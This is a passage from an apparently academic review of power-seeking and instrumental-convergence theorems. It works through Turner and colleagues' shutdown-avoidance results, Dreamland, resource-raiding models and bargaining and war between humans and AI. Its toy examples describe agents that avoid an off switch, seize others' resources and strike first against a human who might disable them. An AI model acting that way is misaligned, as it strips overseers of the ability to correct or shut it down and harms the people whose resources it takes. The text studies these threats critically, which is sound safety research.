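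He also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world resemble the goal more closely. A larger bank balance doesn't make the world more like one where he has bought the gum, so that account doesn't support the premise either. For open-ended goals such as calculating digits of pi, he grants that *having* more resources may generally help, but *pursuing* them may not, because grabbing a fortune is harder than earning a modest income and can fail in worse ways.

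An agent that maximizes expected utility compares its options with one another, so it already takes Sharadin's point into account. But it also takes account of small differences that he doesn't mention. Suppose a shopper with a dollar has a 99% chance of getting the gum, because the shop might be closed, and a million dollars would raise this to 99.9%. If trying to steal the million carries a 2% risk of arrest, which would mean no gum, the attempt gives a total chance of about 97.9%, and the shopper does better to settle for the dollar. If the risk of arrest is only 0.1%, the total is about 99.8%, and a shopper who cares only about the gum should try to steal the million.

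Greater ability can therefore turn a modest goal into a reason for extreme acts, provided the agent has no other values and no level of confidence at which it stops trying to improve its odds. Gallow warns against assuming that costs fall as intelligence rises, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. The warning applies to a dislike of stealing, which a cleverer thief might feel just as strongly, but much less to the risk of getting caught, which cleverness can reduce.

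## Optimal policies in Markov decision processes

The agents that Gallow and Tarsney describe care about final outcomes. An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) collects reward at every step, so the states it passes through and the time it spends in each also matter. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied what such agents do when the reward function is unknown. They proved that the way states connect can be enough to make some actions optimal for most reward functions, and that avoiding shutdown is often one of those actions.

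The agent in these theorems has a finite map, knows it perfectly, always sees which state it is in and follows an optimal policy.

### Options as visits

Suppose the robot is in the hall of a slightly larger building. It can walk into a corridor and from there into a workshop or a library, where it stays for good. Or it can press a switch that starts a one-step countdown, after which the robot is Off for good.

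Turner and colleagues start with a map like this one, before anybody has attached rewards to it. They describe each policy by how often it takes the agent to each state, and they count a visit *t* steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. The result is the policy's visit distribution. At γ = 0.9, the robot has three:

| Policy | Hall | Corridor | Workshop | Library | Countdown | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
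| Go to the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the library | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The value of a policy under any reward function is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The rows of the table are therefore the robot's options, and a state gives an agent more options if more rows start from it. Some rows never matter: if the robot could also walk back and forth between two rooms, for example, no reward function would make that better than staying in whichever room has the higher reward.

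### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(*s*, γ) be the value of the best policy from state *s* under a reward function R. Averaging this over many reward functions gives a rough measure of how useful it is to be in *s*. They then make two corrections. They subtract R(*s*), because an agent already in *s* has no control over that reward, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

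POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where E is the average over whatever distribution of reward functions the modeller has chosen.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From the countdown state, the robot can only go to Off, where it collects R(Off) at every later step. The discount weights γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), which the scaling factor in POWER cancels, so the countdown state's POWER is the average of R(Off), or 1/2. From the corridor, the robot can pick the better of two rooms, so the corridor's POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, or 2/3. Both values hold at every discount rate.

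The robot's choice in the hall does depend on the discount rate. If only the distant future counts, the robot heads for the best of the three end states, two of which are reached through the corridor, so it leaves with probability 2/3. For a less patient robot, the rewards of the corridor and the countdown also matter, and these don't depend on how many options follow. Its probability of leaving is about 62% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 50% as γ approaches 0, where it compares only the rewards of the two possible next states.

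Something similar happens in computer chess. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it finds. Beal and Smith made these scores random and found that versions of the program that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't look as far. A move that leaves more positions within reach is more likely to lead to one with a very high random score. Searching deeper therefore made the program keep its pieces mobile, which helps in chess.

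POWER measures how well an agent can do on average, so an action that leads to higher POWER can be optimal less often than an alternative. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north keeps three end states within reach and gives a POWER of 3/4, while going north-east keeps only two of them and gives 2/3. With uniform rewards, going north-east is still optimal two times in three, because the best end state is usually one of those two and going north would be a detour.

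POWER also depends heavily on the chosen distribution. If the modeller is certain that Off has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, the countdown has a POWER of 1 and the corridor has a POWER of 0.

### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare reward functions in families, each formed by rearranging one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every family, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is. They define "most" the same way for probability distributions over rewards, with a single known reward function as a special case.

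For example, one family of reward functions gives a reward of 1 to one of the six states and 0 to the others. Walking into the corridor is better if the 1 is in the corridor, the workshop or the library. Pressing the switch is better if the 1 is in the countdown or Off, and the robot is indifferent if the 1 is in the hall. Walking into the corridor is therefore better for three of the six reward functions, and pressing the switch for two.

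The corridor can't lose in any family, because its options contain a copy of the switch's options. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Swapping the countdown with the corridor and Off with the workshop turns the table's row for the switch into the row for the workshop, and the corridor has the library as an extra option.

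Turner and colleagues prove two theorems about copies, both of which hold at every discount rate:

- If the options from state *s* contain a copy of those from state *s*′, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s*′ for most distributions over rewards.
- If the options after act *a* contain a copy of those after act *a*′, and the agent has no other way to reach the states involved, then *a* is at least as likely as *a*′ to be optimal for most distributions over rewards.

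The proof pairs each reward function that makes the switch strictly better than the corridor with the function produced by the swap above. Under the swapped function, the route to the workshop earns what the switch earned before, and the switch earns what that route earned, so the corridor is strictly better. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour the switch can't outnumber those that favour the corridor. The reverse pairing can fail, because a function that rewards only the library favours the corridor both before and after the swap.

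Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so would permanently remove options.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) rightly stresses that the result concerns most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all. "Most" is a count that weights every member of a family equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be likelier than others in practice. The count becomes a probability if all the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, as in the uniform example, because every rearrangement of them is then equally likely.

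### Shutdown and the long run

The theorem about acts needs an exact copy, and a small change to the map can destroy it. Suppose the switch works at once instead of after a countdown. At γ = 0.9, pressing it now gives 1 discounted visit to the hall and 9 to Off. Relabelling the states cannot turn this into 1 visit to the hall, 0.9 to a corridor and 8.1 to a room, so the theorem no longer applies.

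The conclusion can also fail. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the rewards 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0 are assigned, one each, to Off, the corridor, the workshop and the library. Switching off is optimal in 14 of the 24 possible assignments. The robot has to pass through the corridor to reach a room, and at this discount rate the corridor's reward counts as much as all later rewards combined. With independent uniform rewards, the robot would still enter the corridor about 58% of the time, so whether the tendency holds depends on the distribution of goals.

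Thorstad restates the theorem and applies it to immediate shutdown at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues instead use a separate result about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future (γ = 1). This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so states it merely passes through have no effect. Copies are much easier to find when only these shares have to match.

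An agent of this kind therefore tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever, provided that it has at least two other such states to choose from. Most reward functions make some other final state at least as good. The robot could stay forever in Off, the workshop or the library, so for most reward functions it does best to end up somewhere other than Off. It can't leave Off, so it has to avoid entering it. This reasoning doesn't rule out visiting a spot in the middle of the workshop where the robot could stand idle forever, because it can leave that spot.

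Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function instead of using the game's score, and find that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying on the next move. But in their model, death leads to a "game over" state that shows the maze as it was at the time, so dying later usually leads to a different final state. An agent rewarded only for reaching one particular "game over" screen has a reason to survive the next move, but only so that it can die when the maze matches that screen. This agent is counted among those that avoid dying, so the theorem gives less support to a general drive to survive than the example suggests.

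The proofs about which actions are optimal in the long run apply only at γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to later work the question of how the optimal actions at γ = 1 relate to those just below it.

Patience doesn't fix every broken copy. Suppose the robot cares only about the long run, but the corridor is dark, so it reaches the room it chose nine times in ten and the other room otherwise. The switch still works every time. If the rewards of the three end states are 1, 0.95 and 0 in some order, switching off is optimal in four of the six orders. For example, when Off is worth 0.95 and one room is worth 1, trying for that room yields only 0.9 on average. Like Tarsney's easy-to-please agent, this robot likes two of the three outcomes almost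 equally and would rather take one of them for certain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the conditions of their theorem hard to meet. If the rewards are instead drawn uniformly, the robot in the dark corridor still leaves about 63% of the time, so a little randomness weakens the tendency in that case but doesn't reverse it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the theorem about acts to argue against its intended lesson. He replaces the Off state with a region called Dreamland, where each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states there but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in the rest of the building. The theorem then favours going to Dreamland over staying among the people outside.

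If we put four such states behind the switch in our example, there are six end states, four of them in Dreamland. A patient robot with independent uniform rewards now presses the switch with probability 2/3, up from 1/3. The POWER of the countdown rises from 1/2 to 4/5, the expected value of the highest of four draws, while the corridor's stays at 2/3. In general, with *n* end states beyond the corridor and *k* behind the switch, the robot leaves with probability *n*/(*n* + *k*).

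Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who takes the original theorem as a warning. They might accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers can easily fix the problem by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Or they might reply that a sophisticated agent would realize that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all of Dreamland about as much as a single Off state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but argues that it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

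I think the reply is correct, and that it weakens the theorem considerably. If all four Dreamland states must share one reward, only three independent rewards remain, and the robot again leaves two-thirds of the time. But the same rule must apply outside Dreamland. Suppose the robot wants to calculate digits of pi, and the workshop and the library contain identical computers. Those rooms then also share a reward, and the robot is as likely to switch off as to leave.

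To decide which states belong together, we need to know which differences matter for the agent's goal. The theorem was appealing because it seemed to make predictions without that knowledge. Its definition of "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards, including those in which one sheep is very valuable and the next is worthless. Anyone who excludes those rearrangements as unrealistic needs a reason, based on facts about the agent, to think the remaining ones are realistic.

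### Who decides what counts as one state?

A related objection is that modellers can get any answer they like by redrawing the map of states. In an online discussion of the theorems, a commenter called ofer argued that POWER depends on arbitrary choices about this map unless the modeller picks the distribution of rewards carefully. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes this objection and rejects it. *MDPs are not subjective* illustrates the objection with a state that might actually be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most optimal policies would lead there. Turner used to find this convincing but came to think that the agent's design and the way its task works determine what the states are.

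This seems right for an existing program. A Pac-Man program that receives the positions of the player, the ghosts and the dots has a definite set of states, and a modeller can't add a million more that the program has no way to tell apart. The argument works less well for future systems, because nobody knows yet how they will represent the world.

It also doesn't answer Thorstad. His Dreamland is a proposal to change the system, and the new states are as real as the old ones. A program may also be able to tell two states apart even if the difference doesn't matter to its goal. So even a correct list of states isn't enough to work out which rewards are likely to vary independently.

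### Goals about the agent's own acts

All these results assume that reward depends on the agent's current state and that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney sees this as a serious limit on their support for the instrumental convergence thesis, which is meant to cover a wide range of final goals. For example, rewards attached to rooms can't express a robot's goal of visiting the workshop before the library unless the states also record where the robot has been.

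Turner later found that the form of the goal can determine whether there is any convergence. He imagined an agent that watches an image of four black or white pixels for fifty steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, its later choices no longer change the image. This loss of control stands in for death.

Suppose the agent's utility depends on the whole sequence of images it sees. If it loses control on the first step, only one sequence is possible. If it starts with any other pixel, it has four choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ possible sequences. In any family of utility functions, for each one that favours losing control, at least that many don't. State-based rewards produce a much weaker tendency, because an agent that maximizes average reward cares only about the image on which it finally settles, and four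 pixels can form at most sixteen images.

If utility depends on the agent's acts as well as on the images, the tendency to stay in control disappears. The number of possible histories is then the same whichever pixel the agent flips first, because even an agent that has lost control can go on choosing among four pixels for 49 steps. Each history that begins with losing control can therefore be paired with one that begins with keeping it. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns every utility function that favours losing control into one that favours keeping it, and vice versa, so the two kinds are equally common.

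This is because such an agent can care about its commands whether or not they have any effect. For example, it might want to choose the third pixel at every step after the first, whatever appears on the screen, and losing control wouldn't interfere with that. Gallow's bias toward keeping choices open still holds in his grand worlds because an agent that no longer exists there has no more choices to make.

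Turner's result therefore depends on the odd assumption that an agent can still make choices after it is switched off. If it can't, only one history follows shutdown and a huge number follow staying on, so counting histories again favours staying on. The assumption makes more sense for a robot whose operator has disconnected its motors but left its computer running.

Most goals in the literature concern outcomes rather than the actions that produce them. But people also give each other instructions about conduct, such as "don't lie" or "stop when I tell you to", and a system could have values of that kind. Counting the outcomes such a system could reach by surviving is little help in predicting whether it would resist shutdown.

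## Agents that need resources other agents hold

The robot in the hall could enter the workshop without taking it from anyone. But land, energy and hardware usually have owners, so an agent that wants more of them has to buy them, take them or do without. The drive for resources threatens other people mainly when taking those resources is the agent's best option, which depends on its goal and on how difficult or risky it is to take them.

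### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to work out when a powerful agent would leave other people's territory alone. Their agent acts in a universe of *n* regions, each of which is in some state *s*ᵢ. At every step it chooses an act for each region and divides a pool of resources among them. Some acts require particular resources, and acts can use resources up or produce new ones. The agent stops after a finite number of steps, and its utility depends on the states in which it leaves the regions:

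U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

It knows all the rules and picks the strategy with the highest total.

Suppose people live in region *h* and the agent is indifferent to it, so U*ₕ* is the same number whatever happens there. The agent may still act in *h* to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of doing this a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it borrows and at some point produces something extra. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from *h*. Their main theorem applies if there is a plan *b* for the other regions and a cheap lunch in *h* that together meet three conditions:

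1. The cheap lunch borrows only resources that *b* leaves idle at the time.
2. It supplies all the extra resources that *b* needs, by the time *b* needs them.
3. U(*b*) > *u*.

Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from *h*. A strategy that extracts nothing from *h* gets at most *u* from the other regions, and *h* contributes the same amount either way, so *b* combined with the cheap lunch does better.

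Another theorem covers agents that do care about *h*. If Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst states of *h*, the result still holds as long as U(*b*) > *u* + Δ.

### When taking stops paying

Whether an agent gains by taking resources from others depends on how much it uses up in taking them, as an example with two regions shows. A robot cares only about the number of paperclips in its workshop. It has 10 units of charge, and each unit makes one paperclip. The farm next door, which the robot doesn't care about, holds another 6 units, and raiding it uses up *c* units. The robot makes 10 paperclips if it stays at home and 16 − *c* if it raids the farm first, so raiding yields more paperclips only if *c* is less than 6.

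If *c* is 2, the raid uses 2 units and brings in 6, so it is a cheap lunch. The robot can then make 14 paperclips instead of 10, and every optimal strategy includes the raid. If *c* is 8, the raid uses more units than it brings in, and the theorem no longer applies. The robot would make only 8 paperclips by raiding, so it doesn't raid. The best choice changes at *c* = 6, where the raid uses as many units as it brings in.

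The farmer can therefore protect the farm with a fence that raises *c* above 6. Selling the charge may also work. If the farmer asks 3 units for all 6, the robot makes 13 paperclips by buying. It prefers this to a raid that costs 4, but not to one that costs 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise predict trade only while it gains an agent more than force would. They were replying in part to Waser and Hall, who had argued that cooperation is useful for most goals. On this model, that claim is reasonable for machines that are not much stronger than the people they deal with.

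The robot's goal also matters. If it wants only 10 paperclips, extra charge is useless to it and the third condition fails. If it values an undisturbed farm as much as 5 paperclips, it stays at home even when *c* is 2, because the raid would bring only 4 more paperclips. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a theorem about such trade-offs adds little to familiar debates about them and doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. He is right that the theorem gives no information about how large Δ will be, and a system with ordinary moral scruples would have a very large one. But the theorem does identify a high *c* as a separate protection that works even if the robot has no scruples.

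The formal definition of a cheap lunch seems stricter than intended. It requires every step to return what that step used. The paper gives solar panels as an example of something that returns the resources used to build it, but they don't meet the definition because the energy comes back only in later steps. This matters little in practice, since the agent compares final results and would build the panels anyway.

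Some writers expect powerful machines to leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could use both, so anyone claiming it would spare Earth must show that stripping the biosphere uses more resources than it yields. They doubt this, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds another 10⁸ joules. The reply works in their model because the agent can act in every region at once. But their first condition also requires the resources needed to strip Earth to be idle. If all of a system's machines are busy on asteroids that yield more, the system will leave Earth alone until it has machines to spare.

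They also built a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of *m* cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell to gain one unit of energy, which scrambles the cell permanently, or use one unit to flip it. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but may weight some regions more than others. If it gives region *h* no weight, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, it burns all of *h*'s cells or all but one. If it gives *h* some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there, and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. So an agent that cares about a region may still rearrange it in ways its inhabitants hate.

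In the Bit Universe, however, an agent can burn a cell without using any resources, and nobody defends the cells, so the example leaves out the protection that kept the farm safe. Tarsney's worry about theorems with narrow assumptions applies here too, because these theorems depend on particular rules about regions and resources. The model also doesn't really represent a second agent. The farmer in our example is just the number *c*, whereas an actual farmer would respond to what the robot does.

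### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each of them can bring about any order with certainty, so by his definition they all have absolute power at the same time. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and stop deferring, because one person can get their way only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves it to others to determine exactly when seeking power means disempowering someone else.

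In a constant-sum game, the most hostile case, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total *K*, so one player's gain is another's loss. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project by Stavrianos that Turner supervised in 2021, defines a player's POWER as the highest expected payoff the player could get while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least *K*, and that it equals *K* if and only if they are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

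In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose both always show heads. The first player already wins every time, and the second could do so by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. Their total is 2, although there is only 1 to win. If both toss fair coins instead, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1. The extra POWER came from the second player's mistake, which the first player could exploit and the second could correct. As players improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, so power becomes scarce.

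One commenter on the post found this fairly obvious, while Turner said he was surprised that the total wasn't constant. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only players whose interests are directly opposed, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals will compete. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, adds the opposite extreme, where all players receive the same payoff and power isn't scarce in this sense, but it offers only a hypothesis about the cases in between.

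Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a case in between, using two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H stood for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. Each agent got an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for each of the 31 × 31 = 961 possible pairs of positions. H first learned its best policy while A moved at random. Harris and simonsdsuo then fixed H's policy while A learned its best policy against it, because they assumed that an AI would learn much faster than a human. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

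| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. For example, when the agents were short-sighted and could share cells, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in a corridor but 0.653 with A at a junction, where A could move in more directions. Harris and simonsdsuo conclude that agents with independent goals are "instrumentally misaligned by default".

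At the junction, A makes H worse off by being harder to predict, not by taking anything from it. Suppose H has two possible moves and cares only about the next step. If A can't move, H picks the better of two random rewards, which is 0.667 on average. If A also has two moves, and H can't tell which it will make, each of H's moves is worth the average of two random rewards. The better of those averages is only about 0.617. H loses out because its rewards depend on A's position. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share cells, A's freedom of movement would make no difference to H.

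The results for agents that can't share a cell are closer to real rivalry. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when adjacent, so both prefer to keep their distance, and the correlation becomes less negative. But far-sighted A can trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest in exactly the positions that allowed this. The effect appeared fairly abruptly at discount rates somewhere above 0.9. Here A gains from H's loss of freedom, although nobody gave it a goal of harming H. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs from a handful of examples. The corridor is a good one, but it doesn't show how often such situations occur in the world.

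### Power over one's own plans, and power over other people

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, think that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. They distinguish three kinds of power:

- **Resource control** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. A president has a lot of it.
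- **Goal-robust power** means being in a good position to achieve your own goal however events turn out. A traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't.
- **Goal-agnostic power** means being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by someone who doesn't know which goal you have. Turner's POWER is a measure of this kind.

Humanity has most to fear from an AI that controls resources. Levinstein and Rushing argue that a capable planner can generally be expected to seek a different kind of power, goal-robust power, which may involve little control over anyone else. A great mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Similarly, an AI that calculates digits of pi might preserve an economy able to build and improve chips rather than seize the chip factories.

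Even in that last example, the people who run the economy might decide to stop spending it on pi, and a plan that guards against this might well include controlling them. Levinstein and Rushing allow that a takeover could be among an AI's best options if it saw humans, or another AI that humans might build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. But an AI with no body might want humans around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity and the internet could make a takeover difficult. They remain agnostic, and personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

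### Strong neighbours and hostile ones

The danger posed by an agent's drive for resources therefore depends partly on how strong the other agents are. This fits Tarsney's view that convergence predicts less in a world of many strong agents than in one where an agent could gain near-absolute power. In the farm example, strong neighbours keep *c* high. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of a paper on how humanity might survive AI, warn that humans may be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. States often leave each other alone because each fears the damage the other could do, but such deterrence requires roughly comparable strength.

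Other AIs might be able to protect humanity. Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model of this, to which we add numbers. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a 60% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, about 60% of them will be on humanity's side and will end up with about 60% of the resources, so humanity survives. The advantage of having many AIs shrinks if they fight instead of bargaining, if the hostile ones can easily destroy humanity anyway, or if making the friendly ones safe also made them less capable.

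Bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) applies a standard model of war to this problem and argues that poor information and promises that neither side can trust are especially likely to cause conflict between humans and AI. Suppose the robot would lose 8 units by raiding the farm this year but, because it is improving quickly, only 2 by raiding next year. The robot has no reason to raid now, but the farmer has a reason to disable it while that is still possible. The robot could promise never to raid, but the farmer couldn't enforce the promise. If the robot foresees that the farmer will try to disable it, it may have a reason to strike first.

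Cappelen and colleagues think that the way people treat AI systems could also strengthen instrumental convergence. They accept a critic's point that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy its rivals, but suggest that AIs may live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. They break the risk into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humanity is to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They claim only that this risk lowers the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

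How the farmer treats the robot affects whether a raid is worthwhile, because it changes how many paperclips the robot can make without one. A raid that uses up 8 units isn't worthwhile if the robot can make 10 paperclips in peace. But suppose the farmer regularly confiscates 8 of the robot's 10 units before it can use them, and a raid would stop this. The robot now makes 2 paperclips if it submits and 8 if it raids, so it raids, even though its goal and the number of units a raid uses up haven't changed.

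Good treatment removes this motive, but it can't always make up for weakness. When a raid uses up only 2 units, the robot can make 14 paperclips by force, so the farmer would have to give it 4 of the farm's 6 units to make peace equally attractive. If a raid uses up no units, the farmer would have to give it all 6.

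## Trained and imperfect decision-makers

The theorems about Markov decision processes assume an agent that always finds the best policy for its reward function. Real systems settle for less, make mistakes and have goals that come from training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that settling for less and making mistakes change the conclusion little. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome within its reach has the same statistical tendency to stay alive. The effect of training is harder to work out, because developers design it to produce some goals and not others.

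### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision rule as something that takes a target θ, usually a utility function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, for example A = {Off} and B = {workshop, library}. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the target turns every target that makes A likelier than B into one that makes B likelier than A. Suppose there are *n* such rearrangements, and no two of them ever lead to the same new target. The main theorem then holds for every family of rearranged targets:

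#{θ : p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)} ≥ *n* · #{θ : p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)}

where # counts members of the family and p(A | θ) is the probability of ending up in A with target θ. The proof works like the one for optimal policies, except that each target that favours A has *n* partners that favour B instead of one.

The simplest case comes from Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, and he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Six utility functions assign 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, one for each possible order. The ghost's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, so *n* = 2. The table shows how many of the six goals favour each side under different decision rules.

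| Decision rule | Fruit likelier | Equally likely | Ghost likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: picks the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizer: picks the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisy chooser: picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^U | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sampler: draws two outcomes at random and picks the better | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
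| Quantilizer: picks at random from the top two-thirds of outcomes | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Averaged over the six goals, each of these rules leads to the ghost exactly one time in three. The rules depend only on utilities, so they treat an outcome worth 10 the same way whether it is a ghost or a cherry, and each outcome is worth 10 equally often. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general theorem for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, as long as B contains *n* copies of A.

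The tendency therefore comes from symmetry among the targets, not from the agent's rationality. The target doesn't have to be a goal. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has no goal. It receives a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six numbers keep it alive.

The theorem does not cover some decision rules. A robot that presses the switch whatever its target is not retargetable, because rearranging its goal does not change what it does. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers, can also fall outside the theorem. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over its options and picks at random from the part with the highest utility. The theorem covers only quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. Suppose a robot's base distribution copies an obedient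 predecessor, with 90% on Off and 5% on each of two rooms, and the robot picks from the best half. It then switches off with probability 100%, 90% or 80%, depending on whether Off is its best, second-best or worst outcome. The robot is therefore likely to switch off under all six goals, because rearranging the goal does not change the base distribution.

The theorem also assumes more competence than its list of bad decision-makers suggests. Its agents may choose final outcomes badly, but they must be able to reach the outcomes they choose. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks a random final outcome usually has to survive for a while to reach it, whereas one that presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

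### Montezuma's Revenge

To cover agents that have to learn, Turner and Tadepalli analysed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects treasure. They reasoned about what different algorithms would do, without training any. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

The player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If a rule picks the first move with the highest reward, then in each family at least four reward functions favour another move for every one that favours the ladder. But if every other first move leads to death, most reward functions over final outcomes favour the ladder, because it is the only way to reach most outcomes. The prediction for the same game therefore reverses depending on whether the target is a move or an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability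 over moves less worrying and less useful to developers.

They then considered agents that maximize a reward based on the final screen, which the player sees after 1,000 steps. Many more final screens are possible if the player has left the first room, since they can show other rooms, more items and different scores. These agents will therefore leave the room for the vast majority of reward functions.

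In the last version, the reward depends only on the items the player is carrying (keys, swords, torches and amulets), each with its own weight. The decision rule is now a training process that takes the weights and produces a policy. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a training process that can find both produces a player who stays with the key, keys must have a higher weight than swords. Swapping the two weights makes the process produce a player who leaves for the sword.

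DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly for its player to leave the first room under any choice of weights. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for such games, can probably find its way around the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because an algorithm's quality depends largely on whether it can train agents for many different tasks. They argued in 2022 that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time posed no danger of resisting their designers only because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions required.

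This is a plausible account of why a convergent drive might appear only above some level of ability. But it is a claim about most reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling weights. The reward function also may not describe the trained agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes the network during training, which doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

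### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to count only the goals that training could produce. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function its developers used. The training-compatible goals are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

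Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in the game CoinRun. The coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with the agent's training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

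Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state, from which it can reach only states that it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, which gives its reward once, with no further rewards after it. Other actions lead toward recurrent states, which the agent can always return to. Rewards are never negative, and the discount rate is high enough that, for some recurrent state, the discounted visits add up to more than one.

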